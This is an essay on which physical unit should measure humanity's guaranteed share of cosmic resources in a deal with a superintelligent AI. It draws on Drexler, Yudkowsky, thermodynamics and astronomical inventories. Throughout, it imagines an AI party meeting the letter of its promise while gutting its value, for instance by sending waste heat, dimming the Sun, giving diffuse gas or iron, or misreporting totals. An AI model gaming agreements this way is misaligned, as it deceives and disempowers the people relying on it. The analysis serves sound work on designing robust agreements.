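# Choosing the Unit for Humanity's Guaranteed Share of Cosmic Resources

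## What a guaranteed share would promise, and the physics needed to measure it

A guaranteed share is a fraction of the resources reachable from Earth that an agreement reserves for humanity. The idea comes up in discussions of a future in which artificial intelligence far surpasses people at everything and controls most of those resources, which include the solar system, the rest of the galaxy, and a great many other galaxies. People might live well in such a future on a small, fixed portion while the AIs do as they like with the rest. The agreement would be between humanity and the AI party, meaning one superintelligent AI or several acting together. It would need an accounting unit, the physical quantity used to measure the share.

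Suppose the AI party promises humanity one percent of cosmic resources. The parties could measure that share in watts of sunlight, kilograms of ordinary matter, joules of free energy, computational operations, or cubic light-years of space. One percent can be worth very different amounts depending on the unit, so an AI party that intends to keep its promise while giving up as little as possible has good reason to prefer the unit in which one percent is worth least to it. No published work compares these units side by side, although proposals to divide up space go back to the 1980s.

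### Inheritance Day and its successors

The best-known proposal appears in an endnote to *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book about machines that build things atom by atom. Drexler weighed three ways of settling who owns space. Under homesteading, a resource belongs to whoever uses it first, so one person could release a self-copying machine and own everything it reached. If society kept re-equalizing shares, the fastest-growing groups would absorb more and more, until everyone lived at the minimum on which any group can reproduce. Drexler favoured a single equal division among all living people. Each person would own their share permanently, could transfer it, and would provide for their descendants from it.

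The division needed a date, which Drexler called Inheritance Day. He suggested 12 April 2011, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight and thirty after the first space shuttle's. To guard against cheating, he proposed that if somebody found a way to raise human reproduction rates tenfold before the date, Inheritance Day would move back to 12 April of the preceding year. This protected the number of claimants against manipulation, but Drexler included no such protection for what they were claiming. He called the meaning of equal division "a messy question best left to lawyers".

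Later readers questioned the proposal's timing and enforcement. Lewis (2009), a biochemist who liked the proposal, thought 2011 was far too soon for any such agreement. In *Re: Land rights*, a message to a mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (2001) doubted that it would hold at all, because homesteaders are on the spot and can drive off intruders, while owners on Earth cannot. Replicators might fortify the asteroids and make the deeds on Earth worthless.

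In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revived Inheritance Day for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. They argue that civilization serves people because people have skill or capital to trade. They worry that once AGI makes human skill worthless, anyone without capital will have nothing to offer, just when a very fast-growing economy is paying extraordinary returns to owners. Space is capital that nobody owns yet, so handing it out takes nothing from an existing owner. They would give people some of it at once and keep most in trust for gradual release, since nobody has practice managing such property.

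They also rely on the Coase theorem, which holds that if titles are clear and trading costs nothing, resources end up in efficient use whoever owned them at the start. By that reasoning, Finney had remarked, the Pope might as well do the dividing. The theorem supports their case less than it appears to, because it doesn't address who ends up rich and it assumes clear title, which an undefined share lacks.

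Peterson and colleagues write that the definition itself "remains unsolved to date". They attribute the difficulty to people valuing the same thing differently, and cite Tracy Harms's "Dividing the Cosmic Pie". That paper appeared with the 1989 proceedings of Nanocon, a nanotechnology conference that met in Seattle that February (Cramer 1989, *Report on Nanocon 1*). They mention letting one party cut and the other choose as a promising way around the difficulty.

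They also quote the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, who imagined humanity negotiating with a powerful alien fleet that cares nothing for people. If humanity got only one galaxy out of 100 billion, Tallinn said, everyone alive would still have 50 star systems of their own. The one-percent promise, measured in galaxies, is a billion times larger.

A star system is a poor unit because stars vary widely in mass and light. Most are red dwarfs, like Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, which has about 12 percent of the Sun's mass and gives off about 0.16 percent of its light. Someone who received fifty such stars would have six times as much as the Sun's owner if the contract counted mass, but only 8 percent as much if it counted light. When people divide an inheritance at random, a poor unit mostly changes who gets lucky. In a deal with an AI, the error would probably favor the AI, because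 it would have the better astronomy and would choose which stars to hand over.

### What a small share would limit

The size of humanity's share matters even if fifty dim star systems sound like plenty. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a shortage of resources is the one handicap that good treatment by a superintelligence cannot make up for. A superintelligence that chooses to keep humanity around can supply medicine, infrastructure and good government about as well as physics permits, using few of its own resources. But better technology cannot add to the supply of matter, raise the speed of light or stop the universe's accelerating expansion.

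The essay describes two ways the limit would constrain people. First, those who wanted to grow into minds as capable as the leading AIs would run out of room, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, and signal delays between stars would slow a mind too large to fit around one star. Second, long after the stars have burned out, everyone will be living on stored resources, and a civilization of a given size with a hundredth of the store will last a hundredth as long. Growth makes this worse, since a population that grows by one percent a year multiplies a hundredfold in about 460 years, a tiny fraction of a star's lifetime.

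*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper about why nobody has seen aliens, makes the related assumption that nearly all goals, including happiness and knowledge, benefit from more resources. That seems right for a civilization with long-term plans. It is much less obviously right for eight billion people who want comfortable lives of ordinary length, and Tallinn's optimism still holds for them.

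All of this presupposes an AI party with some regard for humanity. Commenters on the essay disputed that premise, citing humanity's treatment of indigenous peoples and of species it drove extinct. The choice of unit matters when the AI party will do exactly what the agreement says and no more. A sloppy unit does little harm if the party is generous, and no unit will help if it cares nothing for people and nothing forces it to keep its promises.

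### Energy, entropy and heat sinks

Most of the candidate units come from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, and the loopholes come from there too.

Energy, measured in joules, is a stock, or an amount. Power, measured in watts, is a flow, and one watt is one joule per second. The Sun's luminosity, the total power it radiates, is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so one percent of it is 3.8 × 10^24 watts. That flow delivers 1.2 × 10^32 joules in a year and 1.4 × 10^28 joules in an hour. A promise of "one percent of the Sun's energy" with no stated duration could mean either amount.

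Energy also cannot be used up. When a car has burned its fuel, every joule is still there, mostly as slightly warmer air. Describing what the car has lost requires entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, given what an observer can tell about it from outside. For W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Measured in bits, the same entropy is log2 W, so one bit equals k ln 2. A memory cell equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has one bit of entropy, and a cell known to hold 0 has none.

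The second law of thermodynamics implies that total entropy, or disorder, does not fall, so reducing disorder in one place requires moving it to another. The place that receives it is a heat sink, which can be anything colder or less disordered than the original system. An engine needs a heat sink as well as a source of heat. If it draws heat from a source at temperature T_hot and releases waste heat at T_cold, it can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of that heat into work. With a source at 3,000 K and a sink at 300 K (roughly room temperature), the maximum is 90 percent. With a source at 310 K and the same sink, it is 3 percent. If the 310 K source is instead paired with the night sky, where the radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 K, the maximum rises to 99 percent.

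Free energy is the part of an energy store that can do useful work, given the temperature at which waste heat leaves. For a store with energy U and entropy S in surroundings at temperature T, the work available is at most the amount by which U − TS can fall. As the 310 K example shows, free energy depends on the surroundings as well as on the store. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) accuse Sandberg and colleagues of confusing energy with free energy in a dispute over whether a civilization should save its resources until the universe is colder.

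Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have. Bennett and colleagues write it as S_max − S, where S_max depends on the system's energy, the kinds of particles in it, conserved quantities such as electric charge, and the volume it can fill. When the difference is zero, the system has reached internal equilibrium and can do no more work by itself.

This example uses invented numbers but adds them up by Bennett and colleagues' rule. Two lumps of copper each weigh 2.6 grams and take about one joule to warm by one kelvin. One is at 400 K and the other at 200 K. When they are pressed together, both settle at 300 K. Their mass and total energy are unchanged, but their total entropy has risen by 0.118 joules per kelvin, or 1.2 × 10^22 bits. An ideal engine could have used the temperature difference between the lumps to do work, but that difference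 is now gone. Under a promise in kilograms or joules, the pair is worth the same before and after.

The lukewarm pair could still drive an engine if it were exposed to something colder, such as the 2.7 K sky. So a figure for negentropy means little unless we specify where the system ends and whether it includes the sky.

### The price of erasing a bit

Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum on the heat a computer releases when it erases a bit, which means resetting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. In surroundings at temperature T, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

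Bennett and colleagues derive the principle from the second law of thermodynamics and the conservation of energy. A memory of N random bits has entropy Nk ln 2. Erasing it brings that entropy to zero, so by the second law entropy must rise by at least as much somewhere else. Suppose it can rise only in what they call a bath, a body so large that its temperature T does not change, such as the background radiation of the sky. A bath is already as disordered as its energy allows, so the only way to give it more entropy is to give it heat equal to T times the added entropy, which is at least NkT ln 2. Because energy is conserved, erasing the memory takes at least that much work, or kT ln 2 per bit.

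Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K and 2.6 × 10^-23 joules at 2.7 K, the temperature of the sky in deep space. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures at room temperature and about 3.9 × 10^22 at 2.7 K, 111 times as many. The amount of computation that a share in joules allows depends on where its owner can dump heat.

With a share in bits of negentropy, the number of bits a civilization can erase need not depend on the outside temperature. The derivation assumed that the entropy had to go into the bath, but Bennett and colleagues point out that a civilization can also push it into any store that has not reached equilibrium, such as the unequal lumps of copper. One bit of negentropy is then enough to erase one bit. Sandberg and colleagues likewise allow erasure to use up something other than energy, for instance a supply of atoms whose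 spins all point the same way, though they expect that making such a supply would take work unless nature provides it. A contract for free energy could therefore guarantee a different amount of erasure than a contract for negentropy, even though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

The principle also sets no minimum energy use for computation itself. Flipping a bit destroys no information, because a second flip undoes it. Replacing two bits with a single bit that records whether both were 1 does destroy some, since a result of 0 leaves three possible inputs. Sandberg and colleagues describe the standard way to avoid this loss, reversible computation, in which the computer saves its intermediate results, outputs the answer, and then runs backwards to restore its starting state. It still needs energy to supply blank memory and correct errors, but it can perform vastly more steps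 than it erases bits.

All of this also matters to people who don't hope to live inside computers. Bennett and colleagues note that the same accounting covers any activity that uses work, including galaxy-scale art projects, where friction takes the place of computing errors. Farming, heating and spaceflight all deplete the same supply.

### Questions for any unit

Even if an agreement specifies "one percent" and a unit, many questions remain, and they are the same for every unit.

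1. What does the unit count? Watts are a flow and joules a stock, and a contract can satisfy one reading while starving the other.
2. Of what quality? Two lumps of copper at 300 K match a hot one and a cold one in mass and energy, with none of the negentropy.
3. Where does humanity receive it? Heat at 310 K is nearly all free energy under an open sky and nearly worthless inside a shell that the AI party keeps at 309 K.
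4. When? An hour of sunlight and a year of it differ by a factor of almost 9,000, and the price of an erasure falls as the universe cools.
5. As a fraction of whose total? Tallinn spoke of 100 billion galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number that anyone from Earth could ever reach at about 4 billion. One percent is a billion galaxies on Tallinn's figure and 40 million on the essay's, and it could be far fewer if the total is whatever the AI party reports that it holds.

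## A share of the Sun's light

The Sun's luminosity is the easiest of the candidate units to check. Astronomers measure the sunlight crossing one square metre at Earth's distance, about 1,361 watts, and multiply by the 2.8 × 10^23 square metres in a sphere of that radius to get a total output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Humanity could repeat this measurement without the AI party's help. Because the Sun is a single object, nobody has to appraise star systems of different mass and brightness. The light also arrives continuously, so people would notice a missed delivery at once, and one generation can't use up the next generation's sunlight.

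One percent of the Sun's light, split among nine billion people, would give each of them about twenty times the energy the whole world uses now. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's present energy use at 633 × 10^18 joules a year, or about 2 × 10^13 watts. One percent of the Sun's light is 190 billion times as much. *How to make the future better* warns that if nobody settles who owns such resources, one country or company could seize a billionfold increase in energy and turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent one.

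The idea of giving everyone a legal claim to part of the Sun seems to come from the philosopher William MacAskill, who discussed "universal basic resources" on the podcast Win-Win with Liv Boeree in January 2026. A listener then sketched how it might work. Each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's wattage. Anyone whose solar collectors took in more than their share would have to rent other people's shares to cover the excess. A public register would list each owner's asking price and match every collector with the cheapest share still available. The rent would work like the dividend Alaska pays its residents out of oil money. Enforcement looks easier than for most taxes, because solar collectors have to be large and sit in sunlight, where inspectors can see them.

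The sketch has some admitted gaps. Charging rent while nearly all sunlight still goes to waste would slow down useful building. A person who could run a million copies of their own mind might claim a million slices, much as Drexler feared that people would have extra children ahead of Inheritance Day. The scheme also leaves out other stars and doesn't protect light on its way to Earth.

An agreement with a single AI party would have another problem, because rents stay high only if tenants compete. If the AI party owned every collector, it would be the only possible tenant, and people with a right to sunlight but no way to collect it would have to accept whatever rent it offered. Collecting one percent of the Sun's light at Earth's distance would take collectors with about 5.5 million times the surface area of the Earth.

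### What Earth's own sunlight costs

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. At Earth's distance d, the light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the fraction is R²/4d². The promised one percent of the Sun's light is about 22 million times what Earth intercepts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this fraction in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) to answer people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. A superintelligence could build a Dyson swarm, a set of collectors that orbit the Sun and capture most of its light. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of the light it could collect. The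 same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to give away $77 for a purpose he doesn't share.

Yudkowsky also rejects the reply that humanity could buy the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that a less productive country can still gain from trade with a more productive one, but not that people on Earth could make more out of $77 worth of sunlight than a superintelligence could.

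His argument concerns an AI with no obligations and no fondness for people, so it is a reason to want a binding agreement. On Arnault's scale, promising one percent of the Sun's light would cost $1.7 billion, and an AI party that begrudged $77 would look hard for ways to reduce that. The simplest would be to choose which one percent to deliver. The AI party could provide 3.8 × 10^24 watts on the far side of the Sun, leave Earth in the dark, and still meet the agreement's wording in full.

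A clause protecting Earth's daylight would close that gap, but it could require giving up far more sunlight than Yudkowsky's figure. Because Earth and the collectors both move around the Sun, a swarm whose collectors can't steer has to leave a whole ring open in the plane of Earth's orbit. A later estimate is that this ring covers about 4 × 10^-5 of the sphere. A ring as wide as Earth looks from the Sun covers R/d of the sphere, which gives that figure and is about 94,000 times the area of the hole.

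That estimate treats the Sun as a point, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the beam of sunlight that reaches Earth is about 860,000 kilometres across. If the ring were only as wide as the estimate allows, people on Earth would see a thin slit of Sun and get less than one percent of their present sunlight. A ring wide enough to let the whole beam through takes up 0.74 percent of the sphere.

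A swarm near Mercury could give up almost three quarters of one percent of its collecting area to a ring-shaped gap that keeps Earth lit. The AI party might then argue that it had already provided most of the light it owed, although nearly all the light passing through the gap would miss Earth. A more careful agreement would count only light that people receive. The AI party could also keep Earth lit while giving up less area. Collectors that can steer aside need to clear only the beam to Earth, about 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere at any moment, and a swarm outside Earth's orbit needs no gap.

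### The same watts as heat

Once a swarm is running steadily, it gives off as much power as it collects, mostly as infrared. A larger swarm runs cooler. A complete shell at Earth's distance from the Sun, one astronomical unit (AU), would settle at about 394 K, and one at 1.7 AU would settle at 300 K.

If humanity's share is defined only in watts, the AI party could meet its obligation by running its computers on all of the Sun's light and then sending humanity one percent of the waste heat. The full 3.8 × 10^24 watts would arrive. But at 300 K a photon carries on average about a nineteenth as much energy as one from the Sun's surface, so the same power comes as nineteen times as many photons, which are too weak to grow crops.

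How much other use they have depends on the recipient's heat sink. The engineer Richard Petela published a formula in 1964 for the largest fraction of thermal radiation that an ideal device can turn into work. For radiation at temperature T and a sink at temperature T0, the fraction is

1 − (4/3)(T0/T) + (1/3)(T0/T)^4.

The Sun's surface temperature is 5,772 K. For waste heat at 300 K and a sink at 288 K, roughly Earth's average surface temperature, the result is 1 − 1.2800 + 0.2831 = 0.0031. The other combinations are calculated the same way.

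| Radiation received | Sink at 288 K | Sink at 3 K |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, 5,772 K | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| Waste heat, 300 K | 0.31% | 98.7% |

Replacing sunlight with waste heat cuts the useful power by a factor of 300 for someone with a 288 K heat sink. A promised one percent share then provides only as much useful power as about 0.003 percent of the sunlight would. Someone with a 3 K sink loses almost no useful power.

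The 0.31 percent figure is below the 4 percent Carnot limit for a 300 K source and a 288 K sink because a surface warm enough to run an engine also radiates most of the incoming energy back.

The figures in the 3 K column are too high to reach in practice. To get 98.7 percent, the recipient would have to shed the last 1.3 percent from radiators at 3 K, where a square metre gives off less than five millionths of a watt. The radiators would need tens of thousands of times the area of a sphere at Earth's distance. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) also treats the radiation between the stars as setting a minimum temperature for any such structure. With radiators at 100 K, an ideal device could still turn 56 percent of the waste heat into work, using a radiator area about equal to that sphere. Under an open sky, then, people might keep about half the value of their share after the swap, instead of only a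 three-hundredth.

The AI party partly controls whether people have an open sky. If it built a complete shell at about 1.9 AU, the shell would settle at 288 K and radiate inwards as well as outwards. Anyone inside, on Earth or in a space habitat, would see 288 K in every direction except towards the Sun. The shell alone would put them in the worse column of the table, even if the AI party never tampered with their equipment.

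A count of watts can reveal very little about the light Earth receives. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated its waste heat evenly outwards, the Sun would look black from Earth, but Earth would receive exactly as many watts as it does today, as waste heat instead of sunlight.

To prevent this, the agreement could require that the power arrive as sunlight, or specify the temperature of the radiation and guarantee a clear view of cold sky. The second version amounts to promising free energy, which is a unit in its own right.

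### A warmer Earth

A swarm outside Earth's orbit does not block Earth's sunlight, but it sends heat inwards. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated the effects of building a swarm from solar panels. Solar cells work badly when they are hot. pv magazine reports that Peters found a temperature of around 400 K at one AU, and a limit of 25 percent on the share of sunlight the cells could convert. Moving the panels outwards cools them but takes far more material. He concluded that only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit could keep the panels cool enough while letting life on Earth continue, and that even then people would need a way to control the planet's temperature.

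His compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 AU, covering 22 percent of a full sphere's area. It would use 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon and produce 15.6 × 10^24 watts of electricity, 4 percent of the Sun's power. Earth would warm by less than 3 K.

A complete sphere would warm Earth much more. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's figure of 140 K of warming for a large sphere. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that life could persist inside a sphere beyond Earth's orbit, unless the temperature control prevents nearly all of that warming. A rough energy balance supports a figure of that size for a shell just outside Earth's orbit. At 394 K, the shell would radiate about 1,360 watts onto every square metre of Earth, day and night, whereas Earth now absorbs a global average of about 240 watts per square metre from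 the Sun.

The promise covers one percent of the Sun's light and does not limit what the AI party does with the other 99 percent. If the share were measured crudely, by watts received, heat from the shell would even count toward it, since that heat would deliver four times as much power to Earth as the Sun does now.

Even if the AI party kept its promise, delivering the power to Earth could be just as lethal. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how much waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. Starting from 288 K, their method gives about 2 × 10^17 watts, less than a ten-millionth of the promised one percent of the Sun's output. If all 3.8 × 10^24 watts arrived on Earth, the surface would have to reach about 19,000 K to radiate it away, more than three times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

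Humanity would therefore have to use nearly all of its share in space, and a promise of sunlight doesn't include the equipment to do so. If Peters's design scales down in proportion, producing one percent of the Sun's power as electricity would take 3.3 × 10^22 kilograms of silicon, a little under half the mass of the Moon. It would also warm Earth by up to about 0.7 K. People with a right to the light but not to the silicon would have to buy the silicon, probably from the AI party.

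### Dimming the Sun

A guarantee of one percent of the Sun's output would provide less power if the AI party dimmed the Sun by removing some of its mass. The luminosity of a star like the Sun rises roughly as the fourth power of its mass, because gravity compresses a lighter star's core less and fusion there is much slower. Removing a tenth of the Sun's mass would dim it by about a third. Removing two thirds would leave about 1.2 percent of the light, and the guaranteed one percent would fall from 3.8 × 10^24 watts to 4.7 × 10^22. The AI party could keep all the extracted gas, because the guarantee covers only sunlight.

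It could offer a respectable reason for doing this. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2025) discusses star-lifting, the removal of enough mass to stop a star from swelling into a red giant, and puts the energy needed at between 2.4 × 10^31 and 2.4 × 10^33 joules a year. The paper classes this as more than starlight can supply within Earth's distance of the Sun, but its limit comes from a line fitted between the scale of a planet and the scale of the universe, and is about one ten-thousandth of the Sun's real output. The Sun gives off 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so star-lifting would use between 0.2 and 20 percent of it.

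Removing mass from the Sun would be slow, however. Lifting a kilogram from its surface and out of its gravity takes 1.9 × 10^11 joules, so removing a tenth of the Sun would take about three million years even if all its light powered the work. The loophole therefore threatens an agreement meant to last as long as the stars, but it hardly matters to anyone alive when the agreement is signed.

Whether this is a loss depends on whether the agreement promises a share of the Sun's power or of the total energy it emits over its life. The Sun will burn only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it begins to swell. A star with a third of its mass mixes throughout and burns nearly all its hydrogen, so it would give off roughly three times as much energy as the Sun will, spread over a trillion years or more. Someone entitled to one percent of the watts would lose almost 99 percent of their power, while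 someone entitled to one percent of the lifetime joules would receive more energy in total, if they could wait.

The AI party could also dim the Sun by reflecting its light back at it. Centauri Dreams' *Dyson sphere feedback a clue to new observables* (2022) describes work by the astronomers Huston and Wright on how a star responds to reflected light. Because a star is a ball of gas held together by its own gravity, it expands and cools when energy returns to it. This reduces the pressure on the core, so the star's luminosity should fall. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) covers the extreme case. Inside a perfect mirror of about the radius of Earth's orbit, the Sun could burn so slowly that its fuel would last until ordinary matter decayed, if it ever does.

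The light outside the mirror would drop to almost nothing immediately, even though no real mirror is perfect and the Sun would need millions of years to swell. An AI party that preferred to save the Sun's fuel for later could therefore cut the flow of light to almost nothing and still give humanity one percent of what remained.

The remedy is to promise a fixed number of watts. If the agreement promised 3.8 × 10^24 watts, an AI party that removed two thirds of the Sun's mass would owe humanity about 80 percent of the remaining light. Star-lifting would then be a bad choice for the AI party unless it had another source of energy.

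### Taking the mass instead

Over the roughly 10 billion years before it becomes a red giant, the Sun will radiate about 1.2 × 10^44 joules. Its mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^47 joules by E = Mc². The light it radiates in that time therefore carries about 0.07 percent of its mass-energy.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues build their paper around this difference. They treat the familiar ranking of civilizations by energy use, from planet to star to galaxy, as a luminosity limit, the most energy anyone could collect from starlight within a given distance. No civilization living on starlight can quite reach this limit, because some useful energy always goes to waste. They also define a higher mass limit, set by all the matter within the same distance. If using matter directly turns out to be more efficient than collecting light, they expect a growing civilization to switch eventually.

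The paper's examples come from pairs of stars in which a dense object, such as a white dwarf, pulls gas off its companion. Vidal has suggested that some of these pairs could be living or technological systems feeding on stars. The paper gives a rate of 2.4 × 10^38 joules a year for the white dwarfs, which is 20,000 times the Sun's output. Nobody has shown that any of these systems is artificial, and some of the paper's rates would be hard to sustain. At the rate it lists for neutron stars, the Sun's entire mass-energy would last about six million years.

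The loophole requires only that an AI party can get energy from matter without first letting the Sun turn it into light, which a fusion reactor can already do in principle. If humanity is promised a share of sunlight, the AI party owes nothing on that energy, however much its method yields. Differences in yield between methods become relevant if the share is measured in matter instead.

If the AI party could eventually use all of the Sun's mass-energy, a full one percent of the Sun's lifetime light would be about seven millionths of the total. Humanity would get even less if the AI party took the Sun apart before it had shone for long, because humanity's share would drop to zero once the Sun was gone.

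Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe a path on which something like this happens early. Computing heats the Earth until a fusion-powered machine planet replaces it. The machine planet's owners then mine the Sun and finally move on to other stars. The researchers think this would require a unified, centralized civilization willing to sacrifice the biosphere. On their slower path, a civilization spreads across the galaxy before it starts consuming stars, and the Sun might survive for much longer. A guaranteed share of sunlight would be safer in that future, but it would cover only one star while the AI party collected the light of billions.

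### What one percent could shrink to

At the outset, one percent of the Sun's light is 3.8 × 10^24 watts, and people with a 288 K sink could turn up to 3.5 × 10^24 watts of it into work. If the AI party removes two thirds of the Sun's mass, the share falls to 4.7 × 10^22 watts. If it then delivers that share as 300 K waste heat, people can turn at most 1.5 × 10^20 watts of it into work. Humanity still receives exactly one percent of the Sun's power, but the two losses multiply, reducing the power available for work by a factor of about 24,000.

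Even that remainder is seven million times the world's present energy use. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so MIRI's figure for keeping eight billion people alive is only 800 gigawatts. The diminished share would be enough for people who wanted only comfortable lives, if they received it somewhere that could shed the heat. But one percent of the Sun's light would not sustain them if the AI party had dismantled the Sun.

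## A share of ordinary matter

A share measured in kilograms would survive even if the AI party took the Sun apart, because nearly all the mass would still exist and one percent of it would still belong to humanity. Most uses barely reduce baryonic mass, the mass of ordinary matter made of protons and neutrons. Burning chemical fuel turns about one ten-billionth of its mass into energy, and a star loses less than a thousandth of its mass by shining for its whole life. The agreement would need no clause about how long deliveries last, and people could leave their share alone for a million years and still have the same number of kilograms.

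Matter is also more versatile than light. Sandberg and colleagues write that a civilization can use it to compute, store information or, "in a pinch", produce energy. A share of matter could therefore provide both solar panels and fuel, whereas people promised only sunlight would have to buy the silicon for their panels. An object's mass is also fairly easy to check from a distance, because it can be calculated from the motion of anything orbiting the object.

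Measuring the share by mass treats a kilogram of hydrogen, iron or black hole as equal. If the AI party chooses which kilograms to hand over, it can deliver the full mass in a form people can hardly use.

### Where the matter is

Sandberg and colleagues inventoried the matter within 100 megaparsecs (326 million light years), a region they treat as a single supercluster of galaxies. The percentages here are calculated from the masses they list.

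| | Mass (kg) | Share of ordinary matter |
|---|---|---|
| Planets and other condensed matter | 3.9 × 10^42 | 0.008% |
| Stars, including white dwarfs and neutron stars | 2.7 × 10^45 | 5.4% |
| Black holes | 8.3 × 10^43 | 0.16% |
| Gas within galaxies | 8.7 × 10^44 | 1.7% |
| Intergalactic gas | 4.7 × 10^46 | 93% |
| Dark matter | 2.8 × 10^47 | not counted |

One percent of the ordinary matter in this region is 5.0 × 10^44 kilograms. The region has 93 times that much intergalactic gas, so the AI party could provide the whole share as gas and keep every star and planet.

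Spread evenly through a sphere of that radius, the gas comes to about one hydrogen atom in every four or five cubic metres. A kilogram of it fills a cube about as wide as the Sun. A circular scoop as wide as Earth's orbit, moving through the gas at one percent of the speed of light, would collect about 80 kilograms a second and take 2.4 quadrillion years to gather the mass of the Earth.

The gas will also get thinner. Sandberg and colleagues cite a rule for which structures gravity can hold together against the expansion of space, which works out to a minimum density of about 18 times the average for all matter. Much of the intergalactic gas is in regions well below that density. Once the expansion settles to its long-term rate, distances in those regions will double about every 12 billion years, and each doubling will cut the gas's density to an eighth.

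The 93 percent figure is based on older estimates, because intergalactic gas is very hard to see. Astronomers can now measure it with fast radio bursts, flashes of radio waves from distant galaxies that last about a thousandth of a second. Free electrons in the gas delay a burst's lower frequencies more than its higher ones, so the delay shows how many electrons the burst passed on its way to Earth. *A gas-rich cosmic web revealed by the partitioning of the missing baryons* (Connor, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) combined 39 newly located bursts with 30 earlier ones and found that 76 percent of ordinary matter is intergalactic gas, give or take about ten points. Another 15 percent or so is gas in halos, the large clumps of dark matter that surround galaxies and clusters. Stars hold at most 9 percent.

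Their main evidence was that every burst from beyond about 1.3 billion light years had a substantial delay for the distance it had travelled. If most of the gas were in halos, many bursts would have missed it and arrived with much smaller delays. The two gas figures add up to 91 percent, which agrees well with the older inventory if its intergalactic row includes halo gas. It seems to, since the inventory has no separate row for halos.

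The exact split is still uncertain. *And Then There WEre Baryons (ATWEB)* (Ayromlou, Voit and colleagues, 2026) compares three simulations of the universe in which 72, 79 and 83 percent of ordinary matter lay outside halos. It also cites an analysis of eight bursts that put the figure at 59 percent. The difference would hardly matter to the AI party, since even 59 percent is 59 times what it owes.

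Much of this gas is extremely hot. In *Locating the missing baryons in the warm-hot intergalactic medium*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the delays of about 2,000 bursts with a map of the faint distortion that hot gas leaves in the sky's background radiation. Assuming a gas temperature of about 2.4 million K, they estimate that the gas makes up 21 to 54 percent of all ordinary matter. The estimate also depends on a model of the gas's pressure.

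Narrowing the agreement to a smaller region doesn't solve the problem. If it covered only matter inside galaxies, the AI party could meet its obligation with interstellar gas, which makes up about 24 percent of the inventory once intergalactic gas is excluded. If it covered only the solar system, one percent would be about ten times the mass of Jupiter, but all the planets together have less than one and a half times Jupiter's mass. Most of the share would have to come from the Sun, and the AI party could assign humanity the gas at the Sun's centre.

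### Fuel and ash

The energy people can get from a kilogram of collected matter depends on what the matter is and what they can do with it. The table gives the fraction of the matter's mass-energy that each use releases. The figure for helium follows from the masses of the nuclei. The figure for chemical fuel comes from *Black Holes at Work* (2009), and the others come from *Radiation processes and models* (2018).

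| Use of one kilogram | Fraction released | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Burning it as chemical fuel | 10^-10 | 9 × 10^6 |
| Fusing iron | none | 0 |
| Fusing helium into iron | 0.2% | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 6.3 × 10^14 |
| Dropping it onto a white dwarf | about 0.01% | 9 × 10^12 |
| Dropping it onto a neutron star | about 10% | 9 × 10^15 |
| Dropping it into a black hole that isn't spinning | 5.7% | 5.1 × 10^15 |
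| Dropping it into the fastest-spinning black hole | 42% | 3.8 × 10^16 |

Iron yields nothing because its nuclei are already about as tightly bound as nuclei can be. Black holes yield so much because matter rarely falls straight in, but orbits in a disc, where friction heats it until it glows. The matter spirals inwards as it loses energy. Once it passes the smallest stable orbit, it falls in without radiating much more. If the hole spins in the same direction as the disc, that orbit is closer in, so the matter gives up more energy before it falls. *Black Holes at Work* puts the maximum for any plausible spin at 32 percent. Fabian and Lasenby (2019), in *Astrophysical Black Holes*, call this the most efficient process known for turning mass into energy, apart from matter meeting antimatter, which is rare.

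Gravity pulls on iron and hydrogen alike, so a kilogram of iron dropped into a black hole releases as much energy as a kilogram of hydrogen. But iron is worthless as fuel to people who have fusion reactors and no black hole. An AI party with a black hole could exploit this difference by fusing the hydrogen it owed humanity all the way to iron, keeping the energy and delivering the iron. Fusion would release about 0.9 percent of the mass as energy, so the AI party would have to add a little more iron to reach the promised weight. If the agreement counted protons and neutrons instead of kilograms, it wouldn't have to add any, because fusion doesn't change their total number. Either way, humanity would receive its full share with no fusion energy left in it.

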